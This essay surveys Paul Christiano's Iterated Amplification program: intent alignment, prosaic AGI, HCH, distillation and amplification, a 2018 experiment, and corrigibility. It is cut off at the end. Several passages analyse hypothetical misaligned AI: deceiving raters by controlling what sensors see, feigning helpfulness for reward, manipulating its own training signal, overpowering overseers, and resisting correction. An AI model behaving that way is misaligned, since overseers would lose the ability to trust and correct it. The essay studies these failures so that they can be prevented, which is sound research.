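# Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification sequence and the prosaic alignment program

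## The problem the 2018 sequence set out to solve

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems that become more capable than people and still try to help them. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it in essays over several years. In late 2018 he began to release them as a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to build advanced AI that does what people intend. The method centers on a training loop in which a human judges a model's work with help from copies of that model. The opening part of the sequence covers what a solution would have to achieve, for which kind of AI, and with what sacrifices, and it barely discusses the loop.

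Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, in 2017 and went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him after he moved to the Alignment Research Center. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that he left OpenAI at the start of 2021 because he wanted to return to theory. OpenAI presented iterated amplification as its own research, and in the company's announcement Christiano and his then colleague Dario Amodei described the work as still preliminary.

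*Iterated Amplification* has a preface and 22 posts in five parts: the problem, the intuitions behind the method, the scheme, the open questions, and some possible approaches to them. Christiano thought the intuitions might matter more than the scheme. The first post after the preface came out on 13 November 2018 and the last in February 2019, but much of the material was older. Of the four essays in the first part, "The Steering Problem" abridges a 2014 document, "Prosaic AI Alignment" dates from November 2016, and "An Unaligned Benchmark" and "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" date from March and April 2018. In the preface, Christiano calls the method a research program rather than a worked-out solution, though he also thought it was the most concrete framework anyone had for aligning AI.

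### Rewards, and where they come from

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure. In supervised learning, the measure is how close the output is to a known right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model (the "policy") takes actions and receives a number, the reward, instead of a right answer. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

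Most of what people want from each other is harder to write down as a reward than winning a board game. The usual solution is a learned reward model. People score or compare samples of the policy's behavior, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the policy then trains against the predictions. Christiano was the lead author of the 2017 paper that popularized this technique, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works because people often recognize good behavior more easily than they can demonstrate or define it. It therefore depends on their recognizing good behavior, and the whole sequence is about what to do when they can't.

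### The steering problem

In the oldest of the essays, Christiano supposes that engineers have managed to reproduce the human abilities to learn, infer, perceive and plan. He asks whether, given those abilities as black boxes, we could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. The programmers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too many and too varied. They could have the AI imitate successful organizers, but then it would never do better than they did. Or they could tell it to maximize the satisfaction of the people in charge, but then it would optimize for whatever they measure. A thorough evaluation requires a lot of resources, and a superficial one would produce a conference designed to score well on it. It would be much easier to give the task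 to a person who cares how it turns out.

To make "as useful" precise, Christiano introduces a particular human, Hugh. A question-answering box is "Hugh-level" if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A learning box is Hugh-level if, after any run of labelled examples, its next guess is on average at least as good as his. H is a box that simulates Hugh or consults him remotely, using the same resources as the Hugh-level boxes. A program P is more useful than Hugh for a purpose X if anyone can efficiently convert every project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P instead. The converted project must not take much more time, computation, money or human labor, or have significant extra side effects.

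The test works by substitution, so Christiano doesn't have to define usefulness. He avoids defining "well-motivated" in a similar way. Either the program must match any human whose abilities the boxes reproduce, or we rely on the ordinary sense of the term, a person who wants the user's project to succeed.

One of Christiano's cases is a box that runs any algorithm in a single step. The box is Hugh-level at every task that someone can state precisely, but it is still unclear how to solve the steering problem with it. More capability does not obviously help, because there is still no way to direct it at something nobody can state precisely. Christiano's worry about leaving this problem unsolved was as much social as technical. Black boxes of this kind would probably be enough to build autonomous corporations that maximize growth, since growth is easy to define. Such corporations could crowd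 out their competitors, lobby for favorable treatment and become hard to uproot.

The substitution test does not work above human level, because there is no Hugh to compare the system with. For such systems, Christiano uses two looser requirements. The system should work toward its owner's interests, and it should be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system that someone could build from the same abilities. The first became his definition of alignment, and the second became his demand that aligned systems be competitive.

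### Trying to do what the operator wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* Christiano says that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This property is now usually called intent alignment. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned. In philosophers' terms, A meets the definition *de dicto* but not *de re*, because A aims to do "whatever H wants" but buying apples is not what H wants. An aligned AI would also weigh whether to ask first, given how much the choice matters to H, how sure the AI already is, and how annoying the question would be, and it might get that wrong too.

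The model here is a human assistant who is doing their honest best. Quite a lot of what might go wrong with such an assistant falls outside the definition:

- The assistant may misread an instruction, or be mistaken about what the operator wants at the moment.
- It may not know enough about the world to foresee a side effect, or enough about the operator to see that the side effect is a bad one.
- It may make moral or psychological errors. Working out which thing is right is a separate problem from getting an AI to try to do the right thing.
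- It may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.
- Containment is excluded as well. A secure box may protect people from an AI with bad motives, but it leaves the motives as they were.

Alex Zhu wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* after long exchanges with Christiano. According to Zhu, the agenda aims at assistants that help people prevent nuclear war or dictatorship, or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress, to the extent that people care about these things and could have managed them anyway. The ability to achieve these outcomes is not itself a goal of the agenda. Zhu notes that a thousand competent humans working for ten years could make real progress on preventing nuclear war, and that an AI might provide the same help sooner and for less.

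Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and one cannot simply infer a model's motives from its training objective. Evolution, for example, optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but few humans are trying to maximize it. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic, and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

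Many readers thought Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the best defense of the narrow definition. Earlier work usually tried to define the right behavior first and then optimize for it. Strongly optimizing for a slightly wrong definition can end very badly, and years of this work had produced mostly negative results. Shah read Christiano as dividing the problem into motivation and competence instead. People clearly can have good motives toward one another, but nobody can write down optimal behavior for another person's goals. A well-motivated but incompetent system will probably cause small problems, though it could still cause large ones.

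Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of Christiano's most persistent critics, accepted that the division could be useful but objected to using it to rank problems. The narrow definition moved some problems he considered urgent from "alignment" to "competence". He wanted work on helping people understand their own values and on defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He argued that even a well-meaning AI might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, invent pleasures they cannot resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He also objected to Christiano's narrower use of "AI alignment", a term that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already used for the whole topic of making advanced AI turn out well. Using the term in Christiano's sense felt to Dai like agreeing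 with Christiano's priorities.

On the historical point, Christiano replied that a 2014 MIRI document had used "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to his own usage, and that he had adopted the term in 2017 only because Rob Bensinger of MIRI disliked his earlier one, "AI control". He also thought the broad definition included too much. If alignment means whatever makes advanced AI produce good outcomes, it includes work on better prediction and most AI research by people who think their research is useful. When the dispute resumed in 2023, he called that definition absurdly broad.

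Christiano agreed that defining a word should not settle what is urgent, and he regretted writing that the problems he left out were "much less urgent", though the sentence is still in the essay. His own use of "alignment" also varied. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note on research funding, uses the term for building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is nearly the sense Dai was defending.

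Shah and Dai would disagree whatever vocabulary they used. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai replied that this is easy to see but hard to do, because what counts as irreversible and high-impact depends on what one values. An AI that is deeply unsure about human values therefore has no safe set of actions to fall back on. I find no good answer to this in the exchange, and the definition of intent alignment could not provide one.

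### Why work on AI without new ideas

In the 2016 essay, Christiano argues that alignment research should concentrate on "prosaic AGI". He uses the term for AI that can replicate human behavior and that people build by scaling up known learning methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. His argument has three steps.

The first reason to work on aligning prosaic AGI is that it might be built. Christiano put the chance above 10%. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think, and he knew of no convincing argument that they would stop short of AGI. Even a low probability could justify the work. If prosaic AGI is possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years, and he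 guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within fifteen years than if it arrives later. Even if people build a different kind of AGI, it would probably share many techniques with prosaic AGI.

Christiano next claims that we would not know how to align it. Reinforcement learning optimizes a concrete, easily calculated reward. He imagines an organization run entirely by a powerful reinforcement learner that maximizes profit. It sells cheaper widgets, but it also influences government policy and manipulates or extorts its rivals. Owners and courts can control such organizations while they are weak, but nobody has a ready way to make them represent the owners' real interests as they grow stronger. Everyone could agree to deploy only handicapped systems, but each party would then gain by cheating, and a few cheats might overtake the honest majority.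 Christiano thought people would probably handle this, but he was unhappy that it was not more certain.

Finally, the work can start now. By definition, building prosaic AGI brings no deep insight that would make alignment easier, so there is little to wait for. Christiano also argues that not knowing details such as the network's architecture slows research by only a limited amount. If the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*, then knowing the answer in advance speeds up research by at most a factor of 1/*p*. For example, if the most likely possibility has a one-in-four chance of being right, a researcher who bets on it is slowed by at most a factor of four.

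Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought the whole project infeasible. They believed that aligned AI would most likely come from a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that we are in deep trouble if AGI comes first. Christiano replied that "nobody can solve this problem" is a claim about every possible solution, which makes it very hard to get right, and he saw no argument for it that was close to rigorous enough. If it were true, it would be worth knowing early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination. Christiano suspected that AI researchers would need to see good evidence that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned before they took coordination seriously. This seems to me a sound case for doing the research, but it gives no reason to expect the research to succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI later raised technical objections to the specific scheme.

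Ten years on, the first step looks much more than 10% likely. The frontier models of 2026 are large neural networks that developers first train to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, then refine by reinforcement learning, partly on human judgments and partly on tasks with checkable answers. This is roughly the scaling of known methods that Christiano described. However, he expected reinforcement learning to play a larger role, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. He later said that he wanted to compete with deep learning in general, and that imitation might turn out to be the main route.

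Not everyone accepts that current machine learning methods will lead to AGI. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a kind of machine learning that nobody has invented yet, one that uses algorithmic tricks found in human brains. If he is right, the methods that align today's models may not work on AGI.

The second step has held up less consistently. Christiano wrote that there was no way to use reinforcement learning to interpret and carry out human wishes, but RLHF now does something like that every day on tasks whose results people can judge. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, also challenged the claim on conceptual grounds. He argued that reward shapes an agent's thinking during training but need not become what the agent wants, so well-chosen rewards might produce an agent that does carry out our wishes. Christiano granted that a policy which gets reward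 need not be seeking it, but he still did not think anyone knew how to choose such rewards, and he invited people to propose a strategy and show that it works. His claim still stands for tasks whose results people cannot judge.

### The system to beat

Arguments about "powerful AI" drift easily, so Christiano keeps a specific design in mind, one that may well be unaligned, and asks how it would cause trouble. The design has three parts, trained in parallel:

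- A generative model learns to predict what the AI will do and observe next.
- A reward model learns from humans, who look at sequences of actions and predicted observations and score them. The humans see the sequences that the system currently finds most promising.
- A policy and a value function learn roughly as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. A search tries out many possible continuations, the policy learns to predict the best move the search found, and the value function learns to predict how well things will go from there.

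Christiano thought this system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if it used very large networks. It would search through long plans for the ones people would rate highly.

Human ratings become unreliable once plans are too complicated to follow, because the rater can then only judge whether the predicted observations look good. Observations give a narrow view of the world, and it is usually easier to control what reaches the sensors than to make the world good. For instance, an AI might cooperate with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts a camera. A human-level schemer could already hide such a plan, and a powerful search for the highest-rated plan is in effect a search for undetectable deceptions.

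Christiano thinks the humans could not reward something safer, such as their own continued control, because it is very hard to tell whether people are in control or only feel that they are, and the system would exploit any difference between the two. The alternative is for people to judge directly whether an outcome is good, which would require them to evaluate whole future worlds under conditions they have never experienced.

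Even with a perfect reward, trained networks might have the wrong goals, because many networks with the wrong goals would do equally well on every case seen in training. Christiano expects a network to begin with a mix of rules of thumb that correlate with reward. As training requires a finer grasp of what people want, the network can improve by adopting better goals, or by keeping its existing goals and learning that appearing helpful earns reward. He expects some of each. When circumstances change, many systems could then start pursuing the wrong goals at the same time, and people might be unable to recover.

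Christiano also describes how repairs can make things worse. A learned reward model may give absurdly high scores to strange inputs absent from its training, which the AI can reach only with considerable control over what it observes. Each time people find such an input, they can correct its score, but the next one is harder to reach. If the reward model is hard enough to fix, people may eventually train an AI that can reach the remaining inputs only by overpowering them.

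Christiano calls this design a benchmark because an aligned system has to compete with it. The more expensive or less capable the aligned version is by comparison, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and accept the risk. That pressure rules out many otherwise sensible safety measures, such as keeping a human in charge of every decision. Zhu's FAQ gives the example of two countries in an arms race that both know the danger but are unwilling to limit the power of their AI. If an aligned design puts them at almost no disadvantage, they can use it and stay in control of what they build.

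Christiano hoped that people would use iterated amplification every time they trained a system by deep learning, which is about as strict a standard as he could have set. But he also allowed for partial success, in which aligned systems don't exploit all the available data and computation but are still good enough to help people in important ways. I think the second standard is the more realistic one for the program. The first requires that aligned systems never be much less efficient than unaligned ones in any field, and these essays don't show that this is possible.

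### How readers took it

The agenda had a reputation for being hard to follow before the sequence appeared. Zhu wrote the FAQ "after being very confused", and Christiano asked for serious errors in earlier drafts to be corrected before he endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views. LessWrong's index page *Research Agendas* dates the FAQ to 1 July 2018, four months before the sequence began. The sequence did not clear everything up. In November 2018, a reader asked how DeepMind's new plan for training AI with reward models related to Christiano's. One of the researchers behind the DeepMind plan answered that he was not entirely sure, and that other people seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda too.

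LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's parent site, later held a review of the best posts of 2018. "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" received nominations, one mainly for Shah's comment on it. Another nominator said the essay had made the core problem clear. According to the *2018 Review* results, 59 of 430 eligible voters voted on 75 posts. Zhu's FAQ ranked among the top ten posts on AI. Christiano's highest-ranked essay, about how fast AI progress might become, was not part of the sequence.

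Chi Nguyen wrote a longer explainer in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published it in August 2020. Nguyen had no background in machine learning, spent about four weeks on the document, and thought that no existing account was both complete and easy to understand. Christiano reviewed part of it, and Nguyen included his comments word for word, even his corrections. For example, Nguyen had written that the method should keep an AI from making catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it was only meant to prevent catastrophes the AI causes on purpose.

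## How the training loop works, with an example

The benchmark system searches for plans whose predicted results people will rate highly. Christiano's alternative starts with a different training target, which he illustrates in a December 2014 essay with an AI called Arthur. Its overseer, the person whose judgments guide it, is again Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this kind of agent approval-directed.

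### Approving actions rather than outcomes

A goal-directed agent takes whatever action it expects to produce the best outcome, so someone first has to define the best outcome. If the definition is slightly wrong, the agent has a reason to hide the error, because people would want to correct it. Christiano thinks approval-directed agents fail more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and hardly looks at the actions he rates, Arthur will do sloppy work, and Hugh will probably notice soon. Arthur also has few permanent commitments. In an unforeseen situation, it does what Hugh would most approve of, which might include redesigning itself or accepting a better overseer.

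Hugh still has to choose the ratings with some care. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate an unnecessary detour 0.995, the detour has an expected rating of about 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

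The main drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both it and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. At chess, it plays moves that Hugh thinks are strong, which may not be the moves that win. As with the benchmark system, a wide enough search will find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. Approval-direction therefore works best when the overseer is smarter than whatever generates the actions.

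*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) predicts that the training loop will never produce very powerful AI and rejects the rest of Christiano's scheme, but defends approval-direction. An agent that maximizes a person's future evaluation has a reason to brainwash that person. An approval-directed agent's plans are instead evaluated by the person as they are now, who would rate brainwashing badly. However, an AGI would need billions or trillions of these evaluations, so a learned substitute would have to stand in for the human, and the substitute might be wrong. The current human also can't evaluate a plan that rests on physics they have never heard of. The post doesn't solve either problem, but it offers human pride as evidence that something similar can work, since a person who admires someone honest usually doesn't want to win that person's approval by a trick.

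### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano compensates for the overseer's weakness by letting Hugh consult Arthur while he rates Arthur's actions. Given enough time, a weak overseer can supervise an agent slightly smarter than himself. That agent then helps him supervise a smarter one, and so on until the technology reaches its limit. Hugh only has to rate a random sample of the proposed actions, because a learned reward model can score the rest.

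This process might lead to what Christiano, in January 2016, named HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. HCH is a hypothetical machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he saw plenty of problems with it.

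The definition has no bottom level, but no Hugh has to ask anything. If each Hugh passes on only easier questions than the one he received, every branch eventually reaches a Hugh who can answer unaided. One can also build the tree from the bottom. The starting machine gives no useful answers, so the next machine imitates Hugh alone. The one after that imitates Hugh with helpers, and so on. If each Hugh consults two copies of the latest machine, the machines after the starting one imitate groups of 1, 3 and 7 people, and the tenth of these imitates 1,023. In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano argues that under some simple technical assumptions, such a sequence converges to something very similar to HCH.

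In weak HCH, Hugh sends a question to a fresh copy, who answers and disappears. In strong HCH, he can ask the same copy a follow-up and tell other copies how to reach it. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the nonprofit Ought, explains that every reply comes with a pointer to the copy's new state, while the old pointer still leads to the copy as it was before the question. Hugh can therefore continue a conversation or go back and ask something else. Strong HCH is more flexible, but once a trained model is more capable than Hugh, he might do best to give it the whole task and keep telling it to continue, which makes it unclear what the human adds.

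No real model can imitate Hugh perfectly. One approximation trains a model to predict what Hugh would say if he could consult the model itself. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a model to produce answers that Hugh, with the same kind of help, rates highly. Neither can be more capable than the underlying learning algorithm, and Christiano suspected that only the reinforcement learning version could match it.

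### From one human to a sequence of models

Christiano published an explicit version of the training scheme, ALBA, in 2016. In "Benign Model-Free RL", from March 2017, he separated the general strategy from that implementation. "Benign" describes a system that isn't optimizing for anything its overseers would reject, even when it makes mistakes. The strategy runs as follows:

1. Start with a benign human, H, and train a fast model, A, on H's judgments.
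2. Let H work on harder questions for much longer, with many copies of A to consult. Together they form a slow but more capable overseer, Hᴬ. This step is amplification.
3. Train a new model, A⁺, on the judgments of Hᴬ. A⁺ runs about as fast as A but is more capable. This step is distillation.
4. Put A⁺ in place of A, and repeat.

*Capability amplification* gives an example of the second step. Someone asks A whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A can't answer. H asks A how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a liter. A answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and H concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. In distillation, A⁺ would learn to give that answer directly.

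Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the explainer that named the scheme iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Cotra's example is a personal assistant. The first model learns to do the job as H would. H then gives one copy of the model the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the budget, and combines their work into better decisions than H could make alone. The next model learns to reproduce those decisions quickly. Cotra's version distills by imitation, or by frequent rewards for steps that look reasonable, because rewarding only the final results could encourage unintended strategies. ALBA and the 2017 essay relied more on learned rewards. Much of the later argument about safety depends on which version a critic has in mind.

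### The two claims

Christiano makes two claims about the sequence of models, neither of which he had formalized. The first is that every agent in it is benign. If H is benign at the start, distillation turns a benign overseer into a benign model, and amplification turns a benign model into a benign overseer, then every later agent is benign too. But this argument is sensitive to small errors. Suppose each overseer consults a thousand copies and a single bad answer can corrupt the result. In the worst case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure becomes one in a million after one round, one in a thousand after two, and close to certain after three. Christiano recognized that failures could grow exponentially, and thought amplification would then have to meet a stronger condition.

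The second claim is that the final agent is competitive with the best that the same learning algorithms could produce. This requires three assumptions:

- For every level of capability below the maximum, there is some agent below that level whom amplification would lift above it.
- Amplification preserves order, so that a more capable agent never produces a less capable overseer.
- Distillation produces a model at least as capable as the weaker of its overseer and the learning algorithm.

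Suppose the sequence stalls at a capability level below what the learning algorithm can achieve. The first assumption implies that some agent below that level would exceed it if amplified. The sequence eventually produces a model at least as good as that agent. By the second assumption, amplifying this model also exceeds that level, and by the third, distillation preserves the gain. So the sequence could not have stalled there. Christiano warns that "capability" is a leaky abstraction, since one agent may be better than another at some things and worse at others.

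The scheme depends most on the first assumption. Christiano calls a barrier that no amount of amplification can cross an obstruction. In his candidate example, H works for only one day, has never seen calculus, and must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no single copy of H would have time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many copies who still write correct sentences about it. Christiano said this sounded hard, and he allowed that capability amplification might just restate the original alignment problem. But it has one advantage over that problem, which is that the model may answer in a second while the overseer built from it can take a day.

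In 2017, Christiano estimated a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the strategy would eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art agents. His estimate covered only agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which don't use a model of the world to plan ahead.

### What the overseer costs

Hᴬ is expensive, and training might need a great many of its judgments. Christiano estimates the extra cost of training as

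*extra cost = slowdown from the safety techniques + (overseer calls per model call × cost of an overseer call relative to a model call)*

Christiano would be happy with alignment adding 20% to the cost of training. The safety techniques add 10%. The overseer gives one judgment for every 10,000 calls to the model, and each judgment costs as much as 1,000 calls. This adds the other 10% (0.01% × 1000).

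The extra cost depends heavily on how often training needs the overseer. Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano gives the example of one judgment per hundred calls. With his other numbers unchanged, the extra cost becomes 10% + 1% × 1000 = 1,010%, which brings the total to about eleven times the ordinary cost of training. He later told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

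Training a separate model for each round would take longer, though perhaps not by much. If each model takes only a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together add 25% to the training time of the last. Developers could instead train a single model and let the overseer consult its current version. Christiano thought this more practical, but it lets the model influence the judgments that train it. The model could manipulate its own reward, and the manipulated reward could then reinforce the manipulation. To prevent this, H could sometimes judge without the model's help, or consult an older version of it. Both remedies partly bring back the separate rounds that the single model was supposed to avoid. Using a single model also makes it harder to ensure that capabilities rise gradually.

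### AlphaGo Zero, without the game

AlphaGo Zero uses a similar training loop. Its network learns to predict the moves chosen by a 1,600-step search, and the improved network makes the next search better. Christiano pointed out in October 2017 that the search is a form of amplification and the training is distillation. For real-world use, he wanted to replace the search, which would optimize for whatever simple goal someone gave it, with something more like a well-meaning agent thinking for longer.

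Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out what keeps AlphaGo Zero's training on course. In a critique that MIRI (2018) published in May with Christiano's replies, he argued that the rules of Go supply an exact measure of success, because they determine who wins however far the network's evaluations drift. He asked readers to imagine a Go network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. One could train a second network to jump to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, continue from there, and repeat. If the original network would stop improving at some point, the copies would have no outside signal to help them improve further. By this argument, amplification can only lead to whatever the starting agent would eventually conclude.

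Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, noticed a related difference. People usually measure a Go program only by its ability to win, so Go has no obvious counterpart to a system that becomes more capable while its aims get worse.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. This leaves the narrower technical question of whether a loop with no outside score can learn anything reliably.

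### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested that on five small computing problems. A hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human. This decomposer, still called H, could break a question into smaller ones and combine the answers, but it never saw the whole problem. The model, A, did see it. To save calls to H, they trained a second network, H′, to predict what H would do. Four processes ran in parallel:

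1. H answers sample questions with A's help, and the program records each subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with A's help.
4. A learns by supervised learning to give the answers from the third process directly.

The permutation task shows how this works. A permutation, σ, shuffles a set of items, and the question is where an item ends up after *k* shuffles, written σᵏ(x). H may look up a single shuffle. For anything larger it cuts the power in half, and if the power is odd it adds one shuffle at the end:

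- σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))
- σ⁶(x) = σ³(σ³(x))
- σ³(x) = σ(σ(σ(x)))

In a smaller case than any in the experiment, five items move in the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 4 → 1. To find σ¹³(1), H asks A for σ⁶(1) and gets 3. It then asks for σ⁶(3) and gets 5. Finally, it looks up where one more shuffle sends 5 and gets 2. H splits the problem only once and relies on A for the sixth powers.

At the start of training, A's replies are random, so they don't help H with sixth powers. But H can work out second and third powers from lookups alone, and A learns those first. H can then use A's third powers to get sixth powers right, and later use A's sixth powers to get thirteenth powers. At each stage, A is less accurate than the combination of H′ and A that it is learning to copy. The finished model answers in a single step and may use a very different method from the halving rule.

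| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing a given point, among 64 points? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
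| Wildcard search | What does a function add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

A learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a comparison model that trained on correct answers. The comparison model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while A needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. A also trained on a very large number of questions, but H′ and copies of A supplied the answers. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both A and H′, but A trained on it about ten times, so generating the answers roughly doubled the computation per question.

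Christiano and colleagues trained one continually changing model, the setup in which Christiano had feared manipulation. To keep training stable, the overseer consulted an average of A's recent versions instead of the latest one, much as Christiano had suggested using an older model. The experiment could hardly have revealed manipulation, because H was a fixed program and A learned to predict answers rather than to earn a reward.

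The results answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the loop converged on the right answers even though nobody told A whether its answers to the full questions were right. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes this as building a training signal from scratch, whereas the method behind AlphaGo Zero reinforces an existing one. But the signal here comes from the halving rule and the lookups, which are both correct and together already determine the right answer. Because the decomposition is exact, the experiment can't test Yudkowsky's deeper worry, which was about starting agents whose reasoning reaches wrong conclusions or stops short, however long it continues.

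Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions involved. They expected real tasks to need far more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model to imitate H. The training questions would also have to cover all the subquestions people might ask, which was easy to arrange for permutations.

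They argued by analogy with human organizations that the method would extend to real work. A person comparing two designs for a transit system could have copies of the model estimate costs, look for risks and check which neighborhoods each design serves, and then weigh the answers. Organizations already outperform individuals this way despite office politics and conflicting incentives, and the researchers thought copies of one model would not have those problems. The copies wouldn't need to work together efficiently, because the next model could learn from ten copies that did only 10% better than one.

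## Keeping the model aligned in every round

The 2018 experiment showed that the loop can learn, but not whether the models keep good motives as it runs. Christiano's claim that every agent in the sequence is benign depends on both distillation and amplification preserving that property, and either could damage it. Distillation may produce a network that behaves well in training but badly elsewhere, and amplification multiplies whatever errors remain. Christiano proposed safeguards against both problems, and he hoped that a more general property, corrigibility, would make small mistakes survivable.

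### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano says he would like to build AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, and fix it if he didn't. They would also keep him informed, help him work out what he wants, leave him in control of his resources, and make sure that later AI systems do all of this too. He calls such an agent corrigible, a word other researchers had often used for narrower behavior, such as respecting an off switch.

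An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected agent might stop pursuing the goal. Christiano instead proposes an "act-based" agent, which serves its overseer's short-term preferences. Those preferences include being able to correct the agent. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it off at that moment. Christiano thinks an agent built to share the overseer's long-term values, and to accept correction only as a means to them, is much more fragile. If it has those values slightly wrong, it and the overseer become opponents.

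He also claims that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more so. An ordinary goal-directed agent with a distorted picture of what its overseer wants would pass the distortion on to any successor it built. A corrigible agent knows that the overseer would prefer a more accurate picture, so it tries to give its successor one. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. If an amplified group of agents drifts a little, it should notice the drift and try to correct it. He grants that some small changes to a mind would still make it lose its corrigibility, and that his argument is informal.

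The agent wouldn't need to know much about people to start in the basin. It has to predict that they dislike being lied to, and Christiano thinks recognizing that a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan. An honest misjudgment would show up as an action the overseer objects to. An agent that merely acts corrigible is harder to catch, since nobody can measure the motive behind an action. Christiano accepts that corrigibility learned in training gives no protection if the network fails on unfamiliar inputs.

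Researchers are still working on how to specify corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) says that earlier work had found no goals that were both corrigible and competitive, and proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could block updates without penalty. It changes the agent's incentives, whereas Christiano hoped act-based agents would be corrigible without special machinery.

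### What the overseer has to know

Reward engineering is the problem of turning an overseer's judgment into a reward that is safe to maximize. Developers can't wait decades during training to see how an action turns out, so Christiano wants overseers to give a high reward only when they themselves expect good consequences. But if a model could predict from historical data that a plan would work, and the overseer can't see why, the model gets no reward for using that prediction, and the aligned system then performs worse than an unaligned one.

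One reader thought a decent person's moral judgment might be good enough. Christiano replied that the overseer would still have the harder task of telling whether people really control their situation, which is the difficulty he saw in the benchmark system.

Overseers also need to know how the model arrived at an action. For example, an overseer who can't see what the model drew on to write a story may not realize that it copied the story from an obscure book. Christiano calls this problem informed oversight. He proposed using an overseer smarter than the model, which amplification is supposed to provide, and giving it some access to the model's thinking. For instance, a second network could share the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and learn to explain the model's actions.

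If informed oversight fails, the overseer may keep approving actions with harmful side effects while the rewards look fine, so the failure could go unnoticed, whereas a loss of competitiveness would be visible. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a proof that informed oversight is impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

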